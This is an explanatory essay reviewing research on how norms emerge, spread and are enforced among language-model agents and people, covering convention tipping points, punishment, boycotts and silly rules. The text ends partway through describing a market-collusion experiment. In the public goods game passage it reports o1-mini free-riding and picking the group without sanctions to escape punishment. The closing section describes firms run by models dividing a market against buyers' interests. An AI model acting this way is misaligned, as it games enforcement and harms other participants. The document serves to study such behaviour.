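Whether a norm lasts also depends on which agents get replaced. In the orchard, the oldest agent leaves. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents play a game about giving to others, and those with the fewest resources drop out at the end of each of ten generations. The paper compares this to users replacing an agent that does worse than its peers. Companies would probably replace purchasing agents for poor performance more often than for age. If a norm costs its followers money and nobody punishes those who break it, the agents that follow it will be replaced first.

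### Norms that start from nothing

A group can also develop norms without any experienced members. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners in the orchard, one in each role, and had each start with a 5% belief that any given candidate norm was in force. They used sampling again, this time with a new draw every 15 steps. After 300 steps, the three often agreed that certain norms were in force, although none of them had started with a norm or punished anyone.

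The researchers measured agreement by comparing two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 95% sure of a norm and the third gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 64%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together) is only 21%. The ordinary average rose gradually during the runs and the geometric mean rose sharply later, so the last doubters were becoming convinced. But the researchers plotted only norms in which belief ended at 95% or higher, so the curves can't show how often a group failed to agree.

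Many of the norms were useless. The appendix gives the fraction of the 13 runs in which each one emerged but mislabels it as a percentage, so "0.61%" means 8 runs. It also lists two norms twice with different counts, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

| Norm that emerged | Runs out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Don't move while the river is more than 55% polluted | 8 |
| Don't move while the river is more than 60% polluted | 8 |
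| Egalitarians must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted | 8 |
| Don't move while facing east | 6 |
| Don't take an apple that has no others around it | 5 |
| Don't take apples from someone else's land | 4 |
| Don't move while facing west | 4 |

The duty to clean is clearly useful, the ban on taking isolated apples may be useful, and a ban on moving while facing east has no purpose.

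Useless norms can start by accident. With 68 candidate norms and a 5% chance of following each, an agent begins by following about three or four at random. If one of these is the ban on moving while facing east, the agent stands still whenever it faces east. The other two agents see it give up apples for no visible reason. Because they assume that everyone else knows the norms, they take this as evidence that the ban is one of them and begin to follow it more often. Their behavior then convinces the first agent that the ban is real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless norms to the violation costs, which give agents a reason to follow any norm they believe in, good or bad. They expect better norms from agents that are more strategic about which ones to follow.

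Even the most common norms appeared in only 8 of the 13 runs, so different groups must have ended up with different sets. This variation is a sign, by Anagnou and Salge's third criterion, that the agents were creating norms and not just responding to the orchard. The experiment is good evidence that groups can agree on norms without punishment, but it also gives reason for caution about groups in which everyone is new.

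### How few people can change a convention?

Some members of a group may try to replace its rules. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

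In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this setting was probably in or near that range.

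A quarter of a group can get everyone else to replace an old name with a new one because people judge by recent experience. The participants behaved as though they remembered about 12 meetings. If a quarter of the people you meet use the new name, you will see it in most of your last 12 meetings about one time in 70, by chance. When that happens, you switch, which makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else. With a smaller minority, these switches are too rare to build on each other, and people go back to the old name.

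Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% tipping point is not universal. In their model, it rises as people's memories get longer. A naming convention also differs from most norms because everyone wants to match, so nobody is tempted to break it. A buyer gains by paying suppliers late whatever other buyers do, so a smaller minority of late payers might be enough to bring the others along. But many people feel bad about breaking a moral rule, as they don't about changing a name, so overturning a moral rule might take a larger minority.

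Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with groups of language-model agents, usually 24 per group. All agents in a group ran on the same model. Each saw its last few results, earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and wasn't told it belonged to a larger group. Groups running on three of the four models agreed on a name by about the fifteenth round, and groups running on the oldest model took longer.

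The minority needed to overturn a name ranged from 2% of the group to 67%. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 running on Llama 3 70B, and the 67%, which is actually a majority, came from Llama 2 70B. Each model found one name easier to settle on, and groups that had settled on the other, weaker name switched much more easily. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name even with no minority present.

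The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on its members' positions in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of up to 100,000 agents using response probabilities taken from four models, including GPT-4o. They tested minorities in groups of 10,000. In a network where a few agents have many partners and most have few, the median minority needed was 16% when its members were placed at random, 3% when they held the best-connected positions, and 35% when they held the least connected ones. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in a network than in a group where everyone can meet everyone. A laboratory test without a network may therefore overstate how hard a group's norms are to overturn.

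A minority doesn't have to stay. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, each agent saw how many others held each of two opinions and then chose one, with no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, a single formula fitted nearly all the choices:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\bigr\}$$

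*P* is the probability of choosing the first opinion, and *m* runs from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures the model's own leaning. For example, a model with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1 chooses the first opinion 60% of the time if the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time if nine out of ten others hold the second.

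When conformity is strong and the model's own leaning is weak, a group can keep an opinion its members would otherwise reject. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the opinion it had adopted under their influence, although no individual remembered them. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was strong, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily.

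These studies cover names and opinions, and most use models from 2024 or 2025. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that language-model agents still behave inconsistently in social simulations. This is a bigger problem for researchers who use the agents as stand-ins for people than for anyone interested in the agents' own behavior. But the thresholds vary so much that a company cannot safely assume one measured on one model applies to the next.

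### What if many newcomers are copies of one model?

Human newcomers usually arrive a few at a time and differ from each other, while AI newcomers could arrive by the hundred and all run on the same model. If half the buyers in a trade switched to such an agent in one year, newcomers would be watching mostly other newcomers. The apple example suggests that a norm starts to fail at about that share of newcomers.

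Copies also make evidence look stronger than it is. A learner that pools its observations treats each neighbour as a separate source. In the apple example, ten refusals raise its belief in a norm from 5% to 96%. But if the ten neighbours are copies that always make the same choice because they share the same guess about the rules, their refusals count as only one piece of evidence, and the belief should rise to about 9%. A learner that doesn't know they are copies will become almost certain of a norm for which it has hardly any evidence. The copies will then see the learner comply and become more certain too. The effect would be weaker with real copies, which see different things and act with some randomness.

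If a learner can tell which agents run on the same model, it could reduce this error by counting them as roughly one witness. It should also give more weight to experienced humans, whose mistakes are less likely to match its own.

Copies of one model meet one of the conditions in Gintis unusually well, since they start with nearly the same beliefs, so they should agree with each other easily. But they may agree on whatever their model is biased towards and ignore the local custom. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had groups of agents choose between pairs of words such as "her" and "his". Groups running on Qwen or Phi mostly settled on "her", and groups running on GPT-4o or Llama mostly on "his", although single agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences between the two. A group could also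 settle on the opposite of what its members preferred at first, so testing one agent alone would not have predicted the group's choice.

The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

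If this carries over to business customs, trades that now handle disputed invoices differently could come to handle them the same way once most buyers run on one model, without anybody deciding they should. The evidence is still indirect, because all the agents in these groups were copies of one model and started without a custom. A trade with established customs and many human members would resist the change more. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest studying mixed groups of people and language models next.

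A model that fails to learn a custom can also have the same effect as a committed minority. If every copy keeps charging suppliers for wastage because it never learned that buyers in this trade don't, its human competitors see the practice constantly and may begin to copy it. Copies that always follow a norm could protect it in the same way, because others would learn it easily from them. In both cases, a large supermarket's purchasing agent would have influence out of proportion to its numbers because it deals with thousands of suppliers. Passaro and colleagues found that a median of 3% of agents could overturn a convention when they held well-connected positions of this kind.

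## How does punishment hold a set of norms together?

The agents in the orchard had a built-in aversion to breaking norms they believed in. Without such an aversion, an agent complies only if others make violations costly. Suppose a violation is worth *r* to the agent, others punish violations with probability *q*, and each punishment costs the agent *s*. The agent will comply when

$$qs > r$$

For example, a supplier that can save £1,000 by cutting corners will do so if that gives it a one-in-ten chance of losing a contract worth £5,000, because its expected loss is only £500. If the chance is one in four, the expected loss is £1,250 and the supplier will do the job properly.

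Sanctions also help onlookers work out what the norms are. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke every part of an arrow, use only dark feathers and make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Someone who only watched them work couldn't tell which of these practices were rules and which were habits. But the others mock one man for making much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers.

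Punishment seems to work better when people know what it is for. In a public goods game, players can pay money into a pot, and the organiser multiplies the total and divides it equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment increased cooperation in such a game when players combined it with a message about the norm. Wynn and colleagues note, however, that online communities often remove or ignore people without explaining why.

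### Why one punisher is not enough

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) modelled a market without courts or police and asked what could stop a seller from cheating. Two buyers deal with one seller in every period. Each buyer pays a price *P* in advance for goods that it values at *V*, and the seller spends *c* to deliver them properly. Sometimes the seller gets a chance to save *c* at one buyer's expense, for example by sending inferior goods. Both buyers see what the seller delivered, and either can refuse to buy in the next period, but neither cares what happens to the other.

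A boycott by both buyers deters the seller, while a boycott by the cheated buyer alone does not, when

$$\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}P < c < \frac{2\delta}{1+2\delta}P$$

Here δ is today's value of a pound earned in the next period. Suppose the price is £100, proper delivery costs the seller £55 and δ is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves £55. If only that buyer boycotts, the seller loses a profit of £45 in the next period, worth £40.50 today, so cheating still pays. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth £81 today, so cheating doesn't pay.

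Deterrence in this market therefore depends on third-party punishment, a sanction from someone the violation did not harm. A buyer that received good service has to turn the seller away because the seller harmed someone else.

### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

The two buyers must also boycott over the same things. A buyer that keeps little stock may consider a two-day delay a serious breach, while a buyer with a full warehouse hardly notices it. If each buyer decides for itself what counts as a breach, the other won't know when to join in and the seller won't know what to avoid.

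Hadfield and Weingast solve this with an institution that decides for everybody which conduct is wrongful. It could be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, and it needs no power to enforce its decisions. A buyer who feels cheated complains in public, and the institution announces whether the delivery was wrongful. If it was, both buyers boycott the seller for one period.

Joining a boycott costs a buyer money, so it will take part only if the institution's rulings are useful to it. Suppose the goods in the example are worth £150 if the seller performs properly and nothing otherwise, and an undeterred seller would cheat this buyer in 20% of periods. The buyer expects a profit of £20 per period (0.8 × £150 − £100), so boycotting once costs it £20. If the boycott prevents all future cheating, the buyer gains £30 in every later period, which is worth £270 today.

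But a boycott deters only conduct that the institution classifies as wrongful. If the institution agrees with the buyer about a share *m* of the cases the buyer considers wrongful, the boycott is worthwhile when 270*m* exceeds 20, which requires agreement in only about 7% of cases. If the seller would cheat in 5% of periods, a boycott costs £42.50 and gains the buyer at most £67.50, so the buyer and the institution must agree in at least 63% of cases.

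A buyer might still skip the boycott, since refusing to buy won't undo a bad delivery. Hadfield and Weingast answer that the buyer boycotts to show it still supports the arrangement. Nobody else can see whether a buyer still finds the rulings useful, so if it skips a boycott, the other buyer and the seller conclude that it doesn't. They stop expecting effective boycotts, and the seller goes back to cheating whenever it can.

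Hadfield and Weingast prove that, in their model, self-interested buyers can keep a seller honest without police, but they don't explain how the buyers would start doing so. The proof also depends heavily on both buyers being needed for a boycott to work. In a trade with a hundred buyers, one absentee would barely weaken a boycott, so each buyer would have a reason to leave it to the rest. In the model, one missed boycott also ends all cooperation for good, which is harsher than in most real trades. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that the arrangement could also survive if people waited for several missed boycotts before giving up on it, but they did not prove this.

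### What a classification institution needs

Only some sources of rulings can coordinate a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast derive the attributes a source must have from what the buyers and the seller need to know.

| Attribute | Why punishers need it |
|---|---|
| Generality | Buyers and sellers must be able to predict rulings on cases that have never come up before. |
| Stability | A boycott today pays off only if the same rules will protect the buyer later. |
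| Clarity, with one final answer | If buyers interpret a ruling differently, nobody can tell whether a missed boycott means confusion or a loss of support. |
| Neutrality | People can't predict rulings that depend on who is judging or what the judge stands to gain. |
| Openness | Buyers need a way to explain their circumstances, or the rulings will seldom match what they consider wrongful. |
| Universality | A buyer won't pay to enforce rules that never protect it. |

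Legal philosophers have long associated most of these attributes with the rule of law, often because they consider them fair. Hadfield and Weingast argue, more practically, that volunteers won't keep punishing without them. On this argument, however, the rules need to protect only those whose help is necessary. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that if a boycott by two members of the elite is enough to deter the seller, the rules don't have to protect a peasant who also buys from the seller. By the same reasoning, if the purchasing agents of a few large retailers came to do all the effective boycotting in a trade, its customs might stop protecting small shops.

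A newcomer also has to find out which institution the group actually follows. An AI agent might find one answer in an official code, another on a trade forum and a third in its colleagues' behaviour. *Normative Modules* (2024) tested language-model agents on this problem in a simulated orchard. Agents with a component designed for the task identified the authoritative institution faster and adapted their behaviour to it. This skill seems at least as useful to a purchasing agent as working out each rule separately, because one reliable source can settle many cases.

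### Who pays for the punishing?

A buyer that stays out of a boycott saves £20 and still benefits if enough others take part. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the general problem, known as the second-order free-rider problem. Those who punish wrongdoers provide a public good, and people who cooperate but never punish can take advantage of the punishers. If people tend to copy whoever is doing best, punishers will become rarer until wrongdoers have little to fear.

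People may punish wrongdoers because they like doing it, or at least feel driven to. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, explore the hypothesis that many humans are predisposed to punish those who violate norms that benefit the group, even when doing so leaves them worse off. They cite laboratory games and studies of small societies. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour, that unfamiliar conduct makes people uncomfortable and therefore less friendly. Software has neither motive unless its training provides one. The discomfort would also be a poor guide for a newcomer, who would find almost everything in the group unfamiliar.

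Groups can also punish members who fail to punish, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986. This extra punishment is also a burden on whoever carries it out, but the burden shrinks quickly from one level to the next. For example, if 5% of actions are violations and members fail to punish 5% of those, only one action in 400 requires punishing a non-punisher. If members neglect 5% of those cases too, only one in 8,000 requires punishment at the next level. Because people gain so little by shirking at these levels, Henrich and Boyd argue that a weak tendency to copy the majority can be enough to keep them punishing. The berry-field agents of Vinitsky and colleagues had a built-in tendency of this kind, because they earned a bonus for punishing whatever the group punished.

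Punishing can also benefit the punisher by sending a signal to others. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which people punish collectively. Punishers signal that they are willing to act and go ahead only if enough others signal too, so nobody has to punish alone. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers also send a signal, but they do it by boycotting.

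A punisher may also earn trust. In a 2016 experiment, people sent more money to partners who had paid to punish someone for mistreating a third person. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reproduced this result with language-model agents, although the effect was a little over half as large. The agents' punishment rate dropped by 16% when the decision was private.

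The language-model result is good evidence that models can imitate the human pattern but weak evidence that they have the same incentives. All the agents punished every time when their prompts didn't give them distinct personalities. They also trusted punishers no more than anyone else unless prompted to consider a partner's past behaviour.

The signalling explanations look the most promising for AI agents because they don't require human emotions. But they apply only when others can see who punished and who didn't. A supermarket that quietly stops ordering from a dishonest supplier sends no signal to other buyers.

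### Punishment can hold up almost any rule

None of these mechanisms depends on the rule being useful, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) show in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Suppose 20 people have a rule that everyone must wear a hat, which costs £10 a year and benefits nobody. Each member pays 10p to fine anyone without a hat £1, and does the same to anyone who doesn't join in the fining. Going bareheaded saves £10 but leads to £19 in fines. Refusing to fine a bareheaded neighbour saves 10p and also leads to £19 in fines. So nobody gains by being the only one to stop wearing a hat or fining others.

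A rule that harmed its followers would be just as stable if the fines exceeded the harm. An agent that learns norms from sanctions therefore can't infer from strict enforcement that a norm is good.

### What groups gain from silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argue that silly rules can help a group, even though following and enforcing them takes effort, because members can learn from them whether people still enforce rules in general.

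In the model, each meeting involves two group members, a potential victim and a bystander, and someone who may break a rule. Some members are punishers, who lose a small amount at every meeting by signalling that they will punish violations. The potential rule-breaker complies only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 from compliance and loses 1 from a violation. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing. Members can leave the group permanently and receive 0, so ignoring the loss from signalling, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers.

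Silly rules add meetings without replacing important ones. If 90% of meetings involve silly rules, a member has ten meetings for every important one, so it can learn a lot about how many punishers there are while taking very little risk.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting. At first, 60% of members were punishers, and members estimated that share accurately and as firmly as if they had made 50 observations. Under these conditions, silly rules only lowered payoffs. Next, the researchers kept the share the same but made members' estimates as weak as if they rested on two observations. A real group might be in this position after many members had left. A single meeting with a non-punisher then lowered a member's estimate from 60% to 40%, which could make leaving look sensible even though the group was sound. When signalling lowered payoffs only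 slightly, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members.

In another test, the share of punishers actually fell to 40%. Groups with many silly rules then collapsed sooner, which helped their members because they were now better off leaving.

A rough calculation with these numbers shows why signalling must reduce a punisher's payoff only slightly when there are many silly rules. A member is the victim in half of its important meetings and gains 0.2 on average in those (0.6 − 0.4), so an important meeting is worth 0.1 to it. When 90% of meetings involve silly rules, a punisher signals ten times per important meeting. If each signal reduces its payoff by 0.02, it loses 0.2 in total and would do better to leave. If each signal reduces its payoff by 0.0005,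 it loses only 0.005, which is less than the 0.1 it gains.

The model assumes that a punisher enforces every rule, so strictness about small things is good evidence of strictness about large ones. This assumption is doubtful for many real institutions, since a firm can be strict about its dress code and still overlook bribery. Before relying on silly rules as evidence, an AI newcomer should check how closely their enforcement matches that of important rules.

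### The poisoned berries

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that silly rules may also help by letting agents practise enforcement. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. Each population had 12 agents, with eight playing at a time. One colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating it, an agent received only 1 point per berry. Agents could also fire a beam that took 35 points from another agent and 20 from the agent that fired it.

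The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour in everyone's view except its own. Any agent that hit the offender with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

Medieval Iceland, like this game, had a central source of rules but left enforcement to ordinary people. A "law speaker" could declare that someone had broken the law, and juries could make the offender an outlaw. Citizens then had a duty to shun the outlaw and could take the outlaw's property without consequences.

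Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after they ate the berry. With one taboo they learned to avoid it, and with two they learned faster. In the middle of training, populations with the second, silly taboo also earned more in total, even though each correct punishment took 20 points off the group's total, the value of five ordinary berries. This advantage was significant in three of the ten training periods, or two after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it did not last to the end of training.

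Köster and colleagues explain that enforcement is a transferable skill. Chasing and hitting an offender works the same way for any offence, but an agent has to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. Across the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance. The researchers also tested agents individually in a room containing only a single berry or offender. Agents trained with the silly rule learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry and to punish the offender.

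*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also reported that some populations relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but only without the silly rule. Each wrongful punishment lost the group 55 points. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more types of berry or the poison took longer to work, although the pattern was uneven.

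These experiments don't solve the second-order problem, because the researchers gave agents large rewards for punishing offenders. Agents built on language models would also probably benefit little from practice, because they can already refuse an order or send a complaint. Silly rules would help them more by giving them evidence of whether a group still enforces its norms.

### The sanctioning equilibrium

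In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell include punishment in a Markov game. A classification scheme, *C*, labels each action in each state as permissible or impermissible. A sanctioning scheme, σ, specifies how each agent responds when it sees a violation. The response can be partly random. A group is in a sanctioning equilibrium when its members put both schemes into practice and no member can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

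This applies to punishing as well as complying. If a buyer could do better by skipping a boycott, the group would not be in equilibrium. The definition therefore requires the group to have solved the second-order problem, but doesn't specify how.

A newcomer doesn't know the classification scheme, the sanctions or how the others behave, so it holds beliefs about all three and updates them as it goes. The essay measures the newcomer's competence by comparing it with an agent that knew each group's equilibrium from the start. If that agent would earn £100,000 a year on average and the newcomer earns £95,000 after sanctions, the newcomer is competent to within £5,000.

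Sanction regret counts punishable actions instead. If the newcomer takes 12 and an agent following the established pattern would take 2, the newcomer's sanction regret is 10, before any discounting.

Whether skipping a boycott adds to sanction regret depends on the classification scheme. If the group has no norm requiring members to punish, an AI buyer that never boycotts anyone can have no sanction regret, even if it makes violations more profitable for everyone else. Low sanction regret therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent helps keep the norms in force.

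### Do AI agents have to punish too?

Hadfield and her co-authors claim that AI agents must help punish violations. The strength of that claim depends on how much more punishment a group has than it needs.

In the silly-rules model, 60% of members are punishers, and staying in the group stops being worthwhile if that share falls below 50%. If agents that never punish replaced members at random, the share would fall below 50% once agents made up more than a sixth of the group.

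A large market could have room for many more AI buyers that don't boycott. Suppose the seller in the boycott example has 100 buyers and can save £20 on every order by cutting the same corner for all of them, gaining £2,000 at once. If proper delivery costs £20, each buyer that boycotts deprives the seller of an £80 profit in the next period, worth £72 today, so 28 boycotters are enough to deter it. If all the human buyers would boycott and no AI buyer would, cheating would become profitable once AI agents had replaced more than 72 of the humans. If only half of the humans would boycott, the limit would be 44. A trade could therefore look healthy for years while AI agents replaced human buyers, then deteriorate quickly. Sellers have different costs, however, so a real market would probably change more gradually.

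Research on people and machines gives the claim only indirect support. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. In the experiment reported in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), researchers grouped three people with a bot labelled as either a human or an AI. The researchers expected the AI label to reduce cooperation, but the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the label did not. This suggests that an AI agent that tolerates violations could affect a group much as a tolerant person would. But the experiment tested only the effect of the label, not what happens when AI agents replace people who punish.

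AI agents may have other ways to give people a reason to cooperate. In the simulations of *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), agents that mimicked human players encouraged cooperation, and the effect grew as they replaced more of the players. To see how this could work, suppose the organiser triples the pot and splits it equally among five players. Someone who pays in £1 gets only 60p back. If an AI agent copies that person and also pays in £1, the person gets back £1.20. Mimicry is of limited use to a supermarket, though, because its purchasing agent can't respond to a supplier's fraud by committing fraud.

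*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) offers a closer test by modelling AI agents that help everybody and others that help only people who cooperate, which resembles refusing to deal with wrongdoers. Helping everybody produced more cooperation when people were only slightly inclined to copy whoever was doing best, while helping only cooperators produced more when that inclination was strong. Competing suppliers are probably strongly inclined to copy, since a firm that ignores a rival's profitable shortcut can lose its business. The result therefore somewhat supports the case for punishment in markets, but less so in a club or an office.

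The essay's claim is most convincing where customers provide most of the deterrence and AI agents make a large share of the purchases. It is less convincing where a court or regulator reliably acts on complaints, because an AI agent can then do much of its part in enforcement by keeping good records and reporting violations.

Other buyers may also learn less from a boycott by an AI agent than from one by a person. A human buyer who gives up £20 to boycott a seller shows that at least one person still supports the rules. An agent's boycott would also lose the seller a sale, but an agent that its developer programmed to boycott would carry on even if every human in the trade had stopped caring about the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly ask whether robots that enforce silly rules might make those rules less useful as signals.

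If AI agents do punish, they have to learn how to punish as well as whom. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that the informal rules about enforcement also vary substantially between societies. A curt email might be enough in one trade, while people in another might expect an open boycott.

Agents should also act on the rulings of a recognised institution rather than their own guesses about the norms, which can be wrong, as they were in the orchard. Public rulings wouldn't stop an agent from abusing enforcement for its own gain, but they would reduce honest mistakes. This matters particularly when many buyers run on the same model, because an innocent supplier could lose most of its customers at once through a single misunderstanding.

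## Do sanctions keep AI agents to the rules when breaking them pays?

A purely self-interested agent should keep a rule whenever the sanction it expects for breaking it exceeds the gain. Agents built on language models may not do this, because they can miscalculate, break the rule anyway, or use the punishment system against competitors. Since 2025, researchers have tested what such agents do when other agents can punish them, when an outside authority fines them, and when their peers can report them.

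### Games in which agents can punish free riders

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and could contribute tokens to that group's pot. The pot grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

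Punishment in this game is strong enough that it can make keeping tokens unprofitable. With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its owner (1.6/7), so an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. But it loses 18 tokens if each of the other six spends one token to punish it.

The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment. A free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

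| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
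| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. They contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini and high-effort o3-mini earned under 40 tokens a round, less than they would have earned if they had contributed nothing and not sanctioned each other. But the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates the evidence. Medium-effort o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, and the figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each.

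o1-mini, the worst free rider, mostly avoided sanctions by choosing the group that had none. In one round, it explained that it would earn the most by contributing nothing, because this group had no way to enforce cooperation. A threat of punishment does little if agents can easily choose a group that doesn't punish.

The models also preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. Preferring rewards is reasonable while everybody contributes, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a token spent on punishment destroys four in total. But it would take 16 tokens spent on rewards to outweigh the gain from free-riding, compared with six spent on punishment.

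The 2026 results conflict. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Four agents played ten rounds of a contribution game, with or without the option to punish. This option raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished.

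Five of the eleven models had little room to improve, since they already contributed at least 89% of their tokens in the last round without punishment. That can explain why punishment didn't help them, but not the falls. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found no gain from punishment at any model size, though it presents this as a secondary result that needs replication. The models that most often punished cooperators started doing so in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so it wasn't revenge.

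*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a group's collective rewards, and the option to punish greatly helped sustain the model's contributions. Without punishment, they reached 81% of the endowment partway through training and then fell to 31%. With punishment available, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

These results differ too much to support a general conclusion about whether AI agents can police each other. Bin Tareaf warns against treating a result from one model as evidence about language-model agents in general, and found that asking one model to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Newer models may also lack the advantage that GPT-4o and Llama had in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

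Letting AI agents write their own rules seems to help them survive only when resources are plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose rules, vote on them and have software carry them out. This raised the rate at which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when there were too few fish to keep all five alive.

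### Fining two firms that divide a market

An outside authority can punish rule-breaking without having to persuade agents to pay for the punishment. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such an authority in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price.

Suppose two firms both sell apples and pears. The first firm grows apples for £40 a crate and pears for £50, and the second has the opposite costs. The price of each fruit in pounds is

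$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

where *Q* is the total number of crates on sale. (These numbers come from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which *Institutional AI* set out to replicate.) If each firm makes its best response to the other, it sells about 47 crates of its cheap fruit and 27 of its expensive one. The price of both is £63.33, and each firm earns £1,444 a round.

The firms can do better by dividing the market, with one selling only apples and the other only pears. Each then sells 60 crates at £70 and earns £1,800, while buyers pay more and get less. Either firm could earn another £200 in the short run by selling 20 crates of the other's fruit, so the arrangement lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate or values the long-run profit.

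Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired firms run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model on both sides or two different ones. They compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each:

- No governance: the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- A written constitution: the prompt also contained a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division.
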